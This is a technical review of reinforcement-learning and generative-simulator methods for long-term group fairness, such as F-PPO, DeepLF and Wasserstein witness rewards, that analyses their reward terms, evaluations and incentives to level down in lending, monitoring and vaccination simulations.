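The term may influence decisions more through the short-term threshold than through W1. When the short-term gap is above δ, random rises in W1 are penalised but random falls are not rewarded, so R averages about −0.004 in the example. Below δ, R averages about +0.004. A decision that brings the gap just below δ therefore improves R by 0.008 on average, about 240 times the direct effect of a repaid loan. This can happen only when the gap is already close to 0.05, but in those cases a term intended for long-term fairness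 mainly encourages short-term fairness.

The term may also be too weak to matter. It is measured in score levels, while the rest of the advantage is in money, so a weight of 1 has no natural meaning. If a loan is one unit of cash, a default costs the bank one unit, while R is typically about 0.01. An implementation that rescales the advantage would change this balance.

Computing W1 from every customer's current score would remove most of the noise and is easy in a simulator, but it would make the one-sided rule in R more harmful. Suppose the short-term gap is within δ and the bank approves a member of group 1 who has a 30% chance of repaying. The loan will probably widen the gap between the groups, and on average it would raise W1 by 0.004. But R counts only falls in W1, so the approval earns an expected bonus of 0.003. Using the plain difference, $\Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1}$, would fix this.

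### Results in the three simulations

Hu and colleagues compared F-PPO with plain PPO, A-PPO and one additional agent in each simulation. In lending, the additional agent maximises profit subject to equal opportunity at every step. Yu and colleagues note that this agent has access to the true score distributions and repayment probabilities, unlike the learning methods. In vaccination, the additional agent, "Max", vaccinates the person with the most infected neighbours.

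In incident monitoring, it is unclear what the extra agent is. Hu and colleagues call it "CPO", list it among the human-designed policies and say it tries to discover the most incidents. In the earlier work by Yu and colleagues, that description fits a simple greedy agent, while CPO stands for constrained policy optimisation, a learning algorithm.

The results are curves, which Hu and colleagues summarise in words. The 0.1 in the table is the only value they state.

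| | Short-term gap | Long-term gap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | F-PPO, A-PPO and the equal-opportunity agent below 0.1; PPO much higher | F-PPO lowest and falling; A-PPO highest and rising | Similar for all |
| Incident monitoring | A-PPO lowest; F-PPO relatively low | F-PPO lowest; A-PPO among the worst | F-PPO high; A-PPO among the worst |
| Vaccination | A-PPO lowest; F-PPO much lower than PPO and Max | F-PPO lowest | Max highest; A-PPO lowest |

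A-PPO's long-term gap rose in lending, which supports the paper's main argument that equal treatment in current decisions does not make the groups' scores converge. F-PPO's lead over A-PPO is less informative, because Hu and colleagues trained F-PPO to reduce the long-term gap, whereas A-PPO, as Yu and colleagues designed it, targets short-term measures. A-PPO accepts any measure of unfairness, so Hu and colleagues could have used W1 in A-PPO too and tested whether F-PPO's own rule adds anything.

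The ablation does not answer this question either. Hu and colleagues trained F-PPO-L, a version with the W1 term but no massaging, and found that it could not guarantee short-term fairness during training. They did not report its W1 or train a version with massaging alone.

Massaging could lower W1 even without the W1 term. Suppose group 1's repayers have the lower approval rate. If massaging has access to individual repayment outcomes, it switches refusals to approvals for group 1's repayers, which raises their scores, and approvals to refusals for group 0's repayers, which prevents their scores from rising. Both changes bring the groups' scores closer together. This could also explain why F-PPO had a lower W1 than the equal-opportunity agent, which is given repayment probabilities but not individual outcomes.

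Hu and colleagues plot only the distance, so the curves also do not show which group's scores moved. They average over 10 evaluation runs in lending and incident monitoring and 200 in vaccination, but do not mention repeating the training with different random seeds.

### The distance in incident monitoring and vaccination

Hu and colleagues use W1 as the long-term fairness measure throughout their method, but they give a formula for it only for loans. In incident monitoring, an agent distributes a fixed number of attention units over several locations. Each unit can catch one incident, and the incident rate at a location falls with the units it receives and rises when it receives none. Hu and colleagues measure long-term fairness in this task "according to the incident distribution over all locations". They estimate this distribution from the number of incidents during training and use the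 true rates in evaluation.

W1 is not an obvious choice for this task. The locations are the groups, so the task compares one distribution over locations with an even split, rather than comparing two groups' distributions of features. W1 would also need a distance between locations. If every pair of locations were one unit apart, W1 would equal the total variation distance, and there would be no benefit from accounting for how far apart states are.

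The short-term fairness measure in this simulation compares each location's share of the attention units with an equal share. Equalising incident rates may require sending more units to locations where the rates rise faster, which widens the short-term gap. This conflict could explain why A-PPO had the lowest short-term gap but one of the highest long-term gaps.

The vaccination simulation divides a social network into two communities and gives out at most one vaccine per step. People are susceptible, infected or recovered. The long-term measure is the "distance between the health states of the two communities", for which the paper again gives no formula. The simulator one-hot encodes the health states, so any two different states are a Euclidean distance of √2 apart. W1 with that distance would be √2 times the total variation distance.

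Whatever its exact formula, a Wasserstein distance between the communities' current health states leaves out part of what happened to each community. Vaccination moves a susceptible person straight to "recovered", the same state people reach after having the disease. If everyone in one community were vaccinated and everyone in the other fell ill and recovered, the distance would be zero. This matters little when runs are short and recovery is slow. In the version Yu and colleagues used, with 20 steps and a 0.5% chance of recovery at each step, fewer than 10% of infected people would recover.

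The ranking of methods in vaccination also depends on the set-up. Yu and colleagues found that A-PPO earned more reward than their Max agent, while Hu and colleagues report the reverse. In Yu and colleagues' version, the Max agent chose people by their total number of neighbours, infected or not, and the epidemic started from the best-connected person instead of a random set. Because the ranking changed between two versions of the same task, F-PPO's results are weak evidence about how it would rank in a third.

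### A later test of the W1 term

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, reran F-PPO-L in a modified loan simulation, with repayment probabilities learned from two real lending datasets and scores that could drift up or down regardless of the bank's decisions. They compared F-PPO-L with two new methods that equalise the groups' total gain in qualifications. In both versions of the simulation for which they report W1, the new methods ended with a smaller W1 than F-PPO-L, even though only F-PPO-L uses W1 in training.

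This result is expected if crediting only the next step is a serious handicap, because the new methods credit each decision with all the gains that follow it. The methods also differ in other ways, including a correction for the groups' different starting scores, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of crediting later gains. Lear and Zhang also report large variation between runs and average over several training seeds, which makes their comparison more reliable than the original one.

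F-PPO also has to learn by making decisions and observing the consequences. Hu acknowledges in the dissertation that this is poorly suited to decisions that affect people's welfare, and that realistic simulators are difficult to build. Another method in the dissertation learns its simulator from past data instead.

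## A Wasserstein penalty computed on a learned simulator

Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, train a neural network on past records to simulate how people's features change after each decision. They use this simulator to predict the W1 distance between two groups' features at a future step T if a lender adopted a new decision model, and they adjust the model to reduce that distance. Their method, DeepLF, compares real features in fixed units, so it cannot lower the distance by relabelling people, as Chi's extractors could. It also accounts for effects several steps ahead, whereas F-PPO credits a decision only with the next step's change. But DeepLF was evaluated on the same simulator used to train the decision model, and the published objective does not ensure that this simulator predicts the effects of decisions correctly.

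DeepLF trains a classifier by repeated gradient descent on simulated data. It has no reward, value function or exploration, so it is not a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. According to *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, most methods for long-term fairness learn policies by online trial and error, without knowledge of how features respond to decisions. DeepLF instead needs only past records.

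### Deployment as a change to one equation

The records contain each person's group S, and their features $X^t$ and decision $Y^t$ at every step t. A causal graph states which of these variables affect which others. In the paper's example, it amounts to two equations:

$$Y^t=f_Y(S,X^t,U_Y),\qquad X^t=f_X(S,X^{t-1},Y^{t-1},U_X).$$

Hu and colleagues assume that the equations stay the same over time and that the unrecorded influences, U, are independent of each other. Independence would fail if loan officers relied on something missing from the records, such as a job reference, that also predicts future income. The simulated benefit of a loan would then include income growth that the borrower would have had anyway.

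Deploying a new model $h_\theta$ replaces $f_Y$ at every step and leaves $f_X$ alone. This is a soft intervention, in contrast to a hard intervention, which would fix the decision at a constant such as "approve". The features that result follow an *interventional distribution*. If a lender used to approve people with scores above 650 and the new model approves those above 620, the interventional distribution describes future scores with the extra loans included. The long-term penalty is the distance between the two groups' interventional distributions at step T:

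$$J_1^T(\theta)=W_1\Big(P\big(X^T(\sigma_\theta)\mid S=s^+\big),\ P\big(X^T(\sigma_\theta)\mid S=s^-\big)\Big),$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ denotes the intervention, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

### Effects that a decision model cannot reach

Group membership S can affect later features X² through a decision Y¹, along a path such as S → X¹ → Y¹ → X². It can also affect them without a decision, as in S → X¹ → X², when people who start with lower savings still have less a year later. A new decision model changes only the effects that pass through decisions. To equalise the groups, those effects have to cancel out the ones that don't.

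Suppose that circumstances outside the lender's control raise group 0's average score by 8 more points per step than group 1's, and that each loan adds 20 points to the borrower's score. The lender must then approve group 1 at a rate 40 percentage points higher than group 0 just to stop the gap from growing. If a loan adds only 5 points, the gap grows by 3 points per step even if the lender approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

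The simulated data for an earlier method, presented in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022), include such outside effects. According to Hu's dissertation, one group's features rise by 1.0 per step and the other's by 0.2, before counting any effect of a loan.

Hu and colleagues accept that long-term parity may be unachievable and leave it to future research to determine when it is feasible. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* reports that Tang and colleagues have proved both possibility and impossibility results for a related goal, in which the hidden causes behind people's features become independent of their group.

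### Three terms in the loss

DeepLF minimises a weighted sum of the future distance, a prediction loss and a measure of direct discrimination:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda_1J_1^T(\theta)+\lambda_2J_2(\theta)+\frac{\lambda_3}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_3^t(\theta).$$

The prediction loss $J_2$ is small when the model reproduces the decisions in the data. If those decisions were biased, minimising $J_2$ pushes the model to repeat the bias, so $J_2$ can conflict with both fairness terms.

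Direct discrimination at step t is

$$J_3^t(\theta)=\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(s^+,X^t)\mid S=s^-\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(s^-,X^t)\mid S=s^-\big]\Big|,$$

with the features again taken from the interventional distribution. It is the change in the disadvantaged group's average approval rate when the model receives the other group's label and the features stay the same. If the model approves 50% of the group under its own label and would approve 60% under the other, $J_3^t$ is 0.10. Because the formula averages before it takes the absolute value, individual differences can cancel. A model that uses the label to raise half the group's chances by 20 points and lower the other half's by 20 points has a $J_3^t$ of zero.

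The published weights for the synthetic loan data contradict each other. In the appendix, Hu and colleagues list a weight of 128.4 with the subscript *l*, presumably for long-term fairness, and 1.0 with the subscript *u*, presumably for utility. In the dissertation, Hu gives 1.0 to $\lambda_1$ and 128.4 to $\lambda_2$, which would put the large weight on prediction. The subscripts make the appendix more believable, but it would be worth checking the settings in the released code before repeating the experiment.

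### Building the simulator and training the model

Phase 1 fits a neural network, $h_\omega$, to the decisions in the records. It uses no fairness terms, because the network is meant to imitate the existing decision rule.

Phase 2 trains the simulator, a recurrent conditional generative adversarial network (RCGAN). Its generator starts from a person's features at step 1. At each later step, it combines an internal memory with the latest decision from $h_\omega$, the person's group and random noise to produce the next features. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish simulated series from real ones, and the generator learns to produce series that the discriminator misclassifies as real. The generator's loss also includes the MMD between real and simulated series, with a weight of 100.

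Phase 3 freezes the generator and trains the fair model $h_\theta$, which starts as a copy of $h_\omega$. In each iteration, the algorithm simulates one set of people who receive decisions from $h_\omega$, to compute the prediction loss, and another set who receive decisions from $h_\theta$, to compute the two fairness terms. It then updates $h_\theta$ and simulates again with the new version until the parameters converge.

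MMD therefore compares real people with simulated ones and helps to train the simulator. W1 compares two groups of simulated people and is part of the decision model's loss, where Hu and colleagues approximate it with the Sinkhorn distance to save computation. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (2026), a later paper from the University of Arkansas, where Hu and Zhang developed DeepLF, uses the two distances in the same way. Neither paper tests whether MMD would work as the penalty between groups.

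### Why realistic features are not enough

Hu and colleagues justify the simulator with an earlier theorem. Under that theorem, a generative network that follows the causal graph and reproduces the recorded data also correctly predicts the effects of interventions, as long as the data determine those effects. The published training objective does not meet the requirement to reproduce the data. The records include groups and decisions as well as features, but according to the appendix, the discriminator and the MMD term receive only the six features.

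Suppose a lender approves a random half of the applicants with a score of 600. Approved applicants move to 610 and refused applicants to 590. A generator could ignore the decision and use random noise to send half of all these applicants to 610 and half to 590. The simulated scores would match the real ones, so neither the discriminator nor MMD would detect a problem, but loans would have no effect in this simulator.

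DeepLF's actual simulator cannot be this extreme, since different decision models produced different gaps in it. But the objective does not ensure that a decision's effect has the right size, or even the right direction, for each group. A simple correction would be to give the discriminator and the MMD term the group and the decision along with the features.

The generator's memory is another departure from the graph. In the graph, the features at each step depend only on the group and the previous step's features and decision, but the memory can carry information from older decisions directly into later features. A well-trained generator may learn to ignore this information, but the architecture does not prevent its use.

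The method also needs past decisions to vary among similar people. If a lender never approved anyone with a score below 600, its records cannot show how a loan would affect such a person, and a neural network's prediction would be a guess. In the paper's data, a random draw determines each decision, so similar people often receive different ones, but many real lenders use fixed cut-offs.

### Does the gradient pass through the simulator?

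A decision model in DeepLF changes the data that it learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this problem in general. Write $D_\theta$ for the data that model θ produces and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on one data point. The derivative of the average loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_\theta}[\ell(z;\theta)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)]+\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\theta'}}[\ell(z;\theta)]\Big|_{\theta'=\theta}.$$

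The first part improves the model on the current data, treating that data as fixed. The second accounts for how changing the model would change the data. Repeated gradient descent, which Hu and colleagues adopt from Perdomo's team, uses only the first part and then collects new data. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes it as gradient descent with a "stop-gradient", which blocks derivatives from passing through the data.

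Taken literally, this would disable DeepLF's main penalty. The W1 term depends on θ only through the simulated features, so if those features are treated as fixed, its gradient with respect to θ is zero whatever its weight. Chi's alignment step has the same omission, although Chi's extractors could at least change the features assigned to each state.

DeepLF's W1 term can therefore train the model only if its implementation passes gradients back through the frozen generator. Hu and colleagues write that they update the model with the gradient of the whole loss, which is compatible with this, but they do not say how they handle the generated data. Binary decisions are another obstacle, because a gradient cannot pass through a sampled "approve" or "refuse", though the implementation could feed the approval probability to the generator instead. The 2026 recourse paper offers indirect support,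 since it trains a network whose outputs affect the Sinkhorn term only through a frozen simulator of the same type, and describes the Sinkhorn distance as differentiable. DeepLF's code would show whether its own implementation passes gradients through the generator.

The choice also determines which theory applies. Repeated gradient descent is meant to find a *stable* model, one that is best for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues show with a small example that another model may do better. In their example, a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where x is +1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θx. With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable slope θ is 0.25, but the slope with the lowest squared error is 0.33, because stronger predictions make the coin more predictable.

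Convergence to a stable model also has conditions. Perdomo and colleagues' result requires a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction) and data that respond only mildly to changes in the model. They measure that response with W1, here between the populations that two *models* produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition for full retraining as a response rate below γ/β, where γ is the loss's minimum curvature and β its smoothness constant. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case in which no stable model exists because the data respond discontinuously. Hu and Zhang's earlier method used a linear model and a regulariser that made the prediction loss strongly convex. DeepLF uses a neural network, so strong convexity is no longer guaranteed. If its gradients do pass through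 the simulator, DeepLF is ordinary gradient descent on a simulated objective, and these results have little bearing on it.

### Simulated loans and Taiwanese credit data

Hu and colleagues built two datasets, each with 10,000 people, six features and 10 steps. The first, SimLoan, is fully synthetic. They generated its initial features with a standard software function and then formed the two groups by clustering, so the groups differ in their features by construction. The second dataset takes its first step from real Taiwanese credit-card records, with sex as the group and six monthly bill amounts as the features, and an artificial rule generates the later steps. They sampled the records equally by sex and label, which removes any initial difference between the groups in the share of positive labels.

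That rule treats $Y^t$ as repayment or default. A ground-truth classifier gives each person a probability of repaying, and the rule draws an outcome from it. Repayment moves the person's features in the direction that raises the probability, and default moves them in the opposite direction. In phase 3, however, the model's *decision* replaces $Y^t$. Approving someone then moves their features as a repayment would, even if they would have defaulted, and refusing someone moves their features as a default would. This removes the danger that Liu and colleagues identified, in which approving risky borrowers lowers their scores.

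The rule may also make the gap easy to close. With a linear ground-truth classifier, the size of each step is proportional to one minus the repayment probability, so an approved person with a 40% chance of repaying moves three times as far as one with an 80% chance. Approving everybody would therefore narrow the difference in repayment probabilities without using group labels. It would be a useful baseline for showing how much of DeepLF's improvement could come from additional approvals alone.

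Hu and colleagues compared DeepLF with four baselines. Three were neural networks trained on the records: one without fairness terms, one with equal approval rates and one with equal opportunity. The fourth, LRLF, was Hu and Zhang's earlier method, which penalises the group's long-term causal effect on decisions. LRLF needs the true rules by which features change, so Hu and colleagues supplied those rules.

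They ran each experiment five times and report the results in charts and prose. With a horizon of 10, DeepLF had similar or lower unfairness than LRLF, in both direct discrimination and long-term distance. The other three baselines were more accurate than the fairness-focused methods, but neither kind of unfairness clearly declined with them. Hu adds in the dissertation that DeepLF's unfairness fell over the ten steps and that LRLF was much less accurate, "probably due to the capacity of the logistic regression model".

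The dissertation's tables for the earlier method cast some doubt on that explanation. The table here gives the last step of those experiments, which ran for five steps on synthetic data and four on Taiwanese data. The gap measures the group's long-term effect on decisions, not W1.

| | Accuracy, synthetic | Gap, synthetic | Accuracy, Taiwan | Gap, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.917 | 0.340 | 0.816 | 0.433 |
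| Equal approval rates | 0.725 | 0.481 | 0.841 | 0.397 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.814 | 0.352 | 0.813 | 0.295 |
| LRLF | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.687 | 0.003 |

On the synthetic data, the unconstrained baseline, apparently a plain logistic regression, reached 91.7% accuracy, while LRLF, also a linear model, reached 69.2%. The fairness terms, rather than a lack of capacity, therefore seem to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. Capacity may matter more on DeepLF's data, which are different, but DeepLF's better accuracy could also come from weaker fairness terms.

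The second experiment sets the horizon at 19, starting from the recorded features at step 10 and simulating steps 10 to 19. Hu explains that this changes only future decisions, as a real lender would have to, whereas a horizon of 10 assumes that the lender could change past ones. DeepLF again did best on fairness. According to the chart's caption, Hu and colleagues trained the models on steps 1 to 10, so it is unclear whether they retrained them for the longer horizon. If they did not, the result is more encouraging, because a penalty at a single step does not stop the groups from separating afterwards.

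It is also unclear whether the Taiwanese result benefits anyone, because the long-term measure compares men's and women's credit-card bills, and a higher bill is not clearly better or worse for the person who owes it.

### Testing on the simulator that trained the model

Hu and colleagues measured every model's fairness in the RCGAN from phase 2, the same simulator they had used to train DeepLF. Training searches for a decision model with a small *simulated* gap, so it can exploit errors in the simulator. Suppose two groups start one unit apart, and a model narrows the gap by 0.1 units per step in the simulator but only 0.06 in reality. After ten steps, a test on the same simulator would show no gap, while the real gap would be 0.4 units.

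The test also favours DeepLF over the baselines. The three neural networks were not optimised for the simulator, so they did not learn to exploit its errors. LRLF was trained on the true rules and then tested on an approximation of them.

The triangle inequality shows what further evidence would help. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the groups' true feature distributions under the new model, and $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ the simulated ones. Then

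$$W_1(P_0,P_1)\le W_1(Q_0,Q_1)+W_1(P_0,Q_0)+W_1(P_1,Q_1).$$

DeepLF minimises the first term on the right. The other two terms are the simulator's errors for each group under the *new* decision model. The MMD in phase 2 measures the error for both groups together under the *old* model. A small MMD also does not guarantee a small W1.

Hu presents t-SNE plots as evidence of the simulator's accuracy. t-SNE displays many-dimensional data in two dimensions, keeping similar points together where possible. The real and simulated points form similar shapes. In further plots, which again show simulated people, the two groups mix more evenly under DeepLF than under the unconstrained network. t-SNE does not preserve distances between clusters, so the plots cannot measure the simulator's error or the remaining gap between the groups.

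Hu and colleagues wrote the rules for both datasets, so they could have run a better test by running each trained model under the true rules and measuring W1 there. Hu and Zhang evaluated their earlier method this way. A real lender does not know the true rules, so the nearest equivalent would be to train a second simulator on separate records, or to hold out a period in which the lender changed its policy and check whether the simulator predicts what followed.

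Later work has not filled this gap. The 2026 recourse paper uses an RCGAN to generate data for both its own method and its baselines. It explains that standard fairness datasets seldom follow the same people over time, which makes such simulators hard to validate. DeepLF's results show that it can equalise simulated groups, but how far people's real features would move will remain unknown until someone tests it on the true rules or on real histories.

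### Closing the gap without using group membership

Hu and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, as part of the motivation for DeepLF. They want to reduce disparities between groups while limiting the use of group membership in decisions. These aims conflict whenever influences other than the decisions sustain the disparities. Lending strictly by credit score treats people with equal scores equally but may leave the gap between groups unchanged. Favouring the disadvantaged group can narrow the gap but may amount to reverse discrimination.

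DeepLF treats the conflict as a trade-off by putting a weighted penalty on direct discrimination. Its decision model still receives each person's group and will use that information wherever doing so reduces the other terms by more than it increases the penalty. A legal ban does not allow this trade-off. The ruling concerned admissions, but a small positive $J_3$ could also be a problem in lending, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As with F-PPO, the bound that links W1 to equal approval rates does not apply, because the model uses the group.

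The direct solution is to remove the group from the model's inputs, which makes $J_3$ zero. The lender can then treat the groups differently only through their features. In the earlier example, where group 1 needs an approval rate 40 points higher to keep pace, a group-blind model would have to approve applicants with features typical of group 1 much more often. If group 1 has lower scores, that means preferring applicants with low scores to those with high ones, which would be costly for the lender and is discouraged by the prediction loss. Hu and colleagues do not report a version without the group input, so their experiments do not show how much of the gap a group-blind model could close.

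Hu and colleagues mention expanded outreach and plans that admit the top few per cent of each school's students as alternatives to changing the decision model, but set them aside to study what learning alone can achieve. In the 2026 recourse paper, the decision model stays fixed and does not receive group membership, and a limited budget is spent on helping people improve their features. This approach could affect disparities that lending decisions cannot, although its training objective still compares the groups and someone has to pay for the help.

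## Using the witness function as a reward to move the visited states

The methods described so far only indirectly influence the states that groups actually visit. Chi and colleagues adjust learned features, F-PPO credits a decision with one step's change in W1, and DeepLF relies on a learned simulator. Adding the witness function to the reward is more direct. Ordinary reinforcement learning then favours decisions that bring the groups' visited states closer together, even many steps later. The derivation is short, and researchers have trained simulated robots this way, but no published fairness paper appears to use it. However, if the penalty weight is too high, the best policy keeps the better-off group out of good states.

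### From a distance to a reward

Let θ be the policy's parameters and f* a witness function for W1 between the groups' visitation distributions:

$$W_1(\mu_0,\mu_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[f^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_1}[f^*].$$

A small change in θ changes both distributions and may also change the witness f*. Because f* already maximises the difference between the two averages, the change in f* has no first-order effect on that difference. The gradient of W1 is therefore the gradient of the difference with f* held fixed.

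Each average is also a return. If $\eta_g(f)$ is the return that group g would collect with f as its reward, then $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_g}[f]=(1-\gamma)\,\eta_g(f)$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta W_1=(1-\gamma)\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\eta_0(f^*)-\nabla_\theta\,\eta_1(f^*)\Big].$$

The brackets contain two ordinary policy gradients, which standard algorithms can estimate from sampled trajectories. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) proves that, for a single decision process, the gradient of any differentiable function of the occupancy measure is a policy gradient whose reward is that function's derivative. Applying this rule to each group, with the other group's distribution held fixed, gives the formula above.

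Now suppose that a designer maximises the groups' weighted returns minus c times W1, where λ is group 0's share of the population. The gradient is the same as if each group had its own modified reward:

$$\tilde r_0=r_0-\frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\lambda}f^*,\qquad \tilde r_1=r_1+\frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\lambda}f^*.$$

If group 1's credit scores have the same distribution as group 0's, shifted down by 40 points, the witness is the score itself. Each extra point then reduces the reward in group 0 and increases it in group 1. This applies to everyone in both groups, so the lender's reward falls when a group 0 member with a very low score improves, and rises when a group 1 member with an excellent score does.

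In each training cycle, the current policy would act on both groups, the designer would estimate the witness from the states the groups visit, and a standard algorithm would update the policy with the modified rewards. The designer must estimate the witness again after each update, because the formula holds only for the current distributions. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* points out that the same trajectories can be used both to estimate the reward and to update the policy.

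The witness function gives each state its own value, whereas the change in W1 that Hu and colleagues add to the advantage in F-PPO does not. Because this value is part of the reward, the return from a loan also includes the values of all the later states it leads to. If both groups share a policy, the designer needs group labels only during training.

W1 does not fully determine the witness at states that neither group visits, so a neural critic's values there depend on how the network extrapolates. If a new policy starts to reach such states, the reward could push it in the wrong direction until the critic has been trained on them.

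### The closed form for MMD

The MMD penalty does not require a critic. The squared MMD is the squared norm of the difference between the two groups' average kernel functions, and differentiating it gives the same formula with 2w in place of f*. The MMD witness function w, from the earlier derivation, is a state's average similarity to the states that group 0 visits minus its average similarity to those that group 1 visits. If the penalty is on MMD itself rather than its square, w divided by MMD replaces f*.

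*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses this reward to teach language models to draw random samples from a stated distribution. Its kernel is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, so the witness is the model's probability of an outcome minus its target probability. The reward is minus twice this difference, and the paper proves that the expected update follows the negative gradient of the squared MMD. When a small model was asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, its probability of heads fell from 67.8% before training to 4.1% afterwards.

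They also found that a sample must not count towards its own estimate of how common it is, because including it pushes the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. With groups of borrowers, the equivalent precaution would be to leave a person's whole trajectory out of the average when computing that person's rewards, since states from one trajectory resemble each other. Each response in their experiments is a single decision with a fixed target, so they tested the closed form but not its use over many steps.

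### When the reward favours levelling down

In the earlier two-state example, groups 0 and 1 spend 0.72 and 0.45 of their discounted time in high, where each step earns a reward of 1. Now suppose that the lender's actions can change these shares. With equal group weights and γ = 0.9, each group's return is ten times its share, so the objective is

$$5\mu_0+5\mu_1-c\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)=(5-c)\,\mu_0+(5+c)\,\mu_1,$$

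where $\mu_g$ is short for group g's share in high. This holds as long as group 0 is ahead, in which case the witness is 1 in high and 0 in low.

| Penalty weight c | Group 0's modified reward per step in high | Group 1's modified reward per step in high | Incentive for group 0 to visit high | Incentive for group 1 to visit high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 8 |
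| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 2.6 | −3 | 13 |

Above c = 5, the lender does better by keeping group 0 out of the good state. If 0.72 and 0.45 are the highest shares the groups can reach, and the lender can lower either one independently, the best policy cuts group 0's share to 0.45. It stops there because the witness changes sign once group 1 is ahead. Group 0's return falls from 7.2 to 4.5, and group 1 gains nothing. Below c = 5, the penalty has no effect on the best policy, because both groups are already at their highest shares.

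The extra incentive for group 1 matters when the unpenalised policy would hold that group back. With a shared policy or a limited lending budget, for example, helping one group may hurt the other. At c = 3, the incentives are 8 for group 1 and 2 for group 0, so the lender should accept a loss of up to four percentage points in group 0's share for each point that group 1 gains. Without the penalty, it should accept a loss of at most one point.

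The lender's profit may also conflict with group 1's interests. Suppose that for every extra step group 1 spends in high, the lender loses a net 0.2 on the loans needed to bring the group there. Group 1's incentive is then c − 1. Any weight between 1 and 5 makes it worthwhile to help group 1 but not to hold group 0 back. A designer would have to find this range by experiment, and it may not exist if the loans are too costly.

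The threshold of 5 comes from λ/(1 − γ). It rises to 50 if γ is 0.99, and drops to 1 if γ is 0.9 and the better-off group is 10% of the population. It also depends on the unit of distance. If low and high are 100 score points apart, the witness function is 100 in high, and the threshold is 0.05.

A penalty on the squared MMD levels down more gradually. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the best policy starts to hold group 0 back at a weight of about 11.8. The incentive to do so weakens as the groups converge, so at a weight of 20 the best policy lowers group 0's share only to 0.61.

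One way to remove the incentive to hold group 0 back is to add the witness only to group 1's reward. The incentives are then 5 for group 0 and 5 + c for group 1, so holding group 0 back is not worthwhile in itself at any penalty weight. However, the update no longer follows the gradient of W1, and the designer has to decide which group is better off, which may be unclear when the state has many features. If the groups share a policy, changes that help group 1 can still hurt group 0.

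*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) limits the difference between the groups' mean scores after a policy has taken effect, and describes this as requiring the decision-maker to invest in the lower-scoring group. The limit requires that investment only if lowering the higher-scoring group's scores is impossible or unprofitable.

### The mechanism tested on imitation learning

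The closest test over many steps comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert without seeing a reward. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, present a method called LWAIL that observes only the expert's states, not its actions. It compares pairs of consecutive states through the objective

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim d^{\pi}}[f(s,s')]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim d^{E}}[f(s,s')],$$

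where $d^\pi$ and $d^E$ are the discounted distributions of state pairs for the learner and the expert. The inner maximum is W1, and a critic approximates its witness. The learner's reward is −f, so it earns more for visiting pairs that are typical of the expert.

LWAIL departs from the exact gradient in two ways. It passes −f through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and stabilises training. It also stores each reward when it collects the experience, so later updates can use rewards from an outdated critic.

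A critic with a gradient penalty measures the straight-line distance between states, but two points on opposite sides of a maze wall can be close in a straight line and many steps apart. Yang and colleagues therefore first train an embedding φ(s) into a "latent" space, using an intention-conditioned value function (ICVF). This network predicts how often an agent starting in one state will visit a second state while trying to reach a third. States from which an agent can reach similar places should then have similar embeddings. The critic takes φ(s) and φ(s′) as input instead of the raw states.

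Yang and colleagues freeze the embedding before imitation begins and use the same one for the learner and the expert, so the learner can't reduce the distance by relabelling its states the way Chi's extractors could. An embedding for lending would need an extra decision, because the same loan can move the two groups differently, and states that are close together for one group may be far apart for the other.

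In the main experiments, LWAIL controlled four simulated robots. It learned from one expert trajectory of 1,000 steps, 10,000 state pairs from random behaviour to train the embedding, and a million steps of its own experience. Scores are normalised so that 100 is roughly expert level. DIFO had the highest average score among the competing state-only methods.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
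|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| LWAIL without the embedding | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |

The witness reward works fairly well even without the embedding. The embedding makes little difference for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a large difference for Walker2D and Ant, and an even larger one in the mazes. In the medium maze, LWAIL scored 144.6 with the embedding and 117.9 without it. When Yang and colleagues slightly varied the starting position, it scored 143.4 with the embedding and −17.0 without it.

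These scores measure task performance rather than the distance between state distributions. They are still good evidence that behaviour changed, because the learner never saw the task's reward and could hardly have reached expert level without visiting states similar to the expert's.

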